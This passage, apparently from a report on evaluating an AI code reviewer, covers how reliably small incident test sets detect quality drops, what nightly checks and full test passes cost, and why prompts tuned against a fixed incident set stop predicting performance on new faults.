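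Anthropic had tested that length limit for several weeks and seen no loss of quality. After users complained, it ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop. A set of 25 incidents couldn't reliably detect a drop that small, since each incident is worth four percentage points. It can detect a reviewer that has stopped working properly, for example because it has lost access to a repository. To catch such failures, a team could run five known faults through the live reviewer every night, for about $15 a night at Opus 5's average price in CRBugBench. A full pass over 25 incidents and 200 sound changes would cost about $670, so most teams could afford one before every change of model or instructions, and another every few months as their code changes.

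If engineers keep adjusting the AI's instructions until it catches 24 of the 25 incidents in the test set, the instructions become partly tailored to those incidents, and the score no longer predicts how the AI will do on a new fault. The team should therefore add each new incident to the set. The fairest test of the current instructions is how the AI does on incidents that happened after the instructions were last edited.
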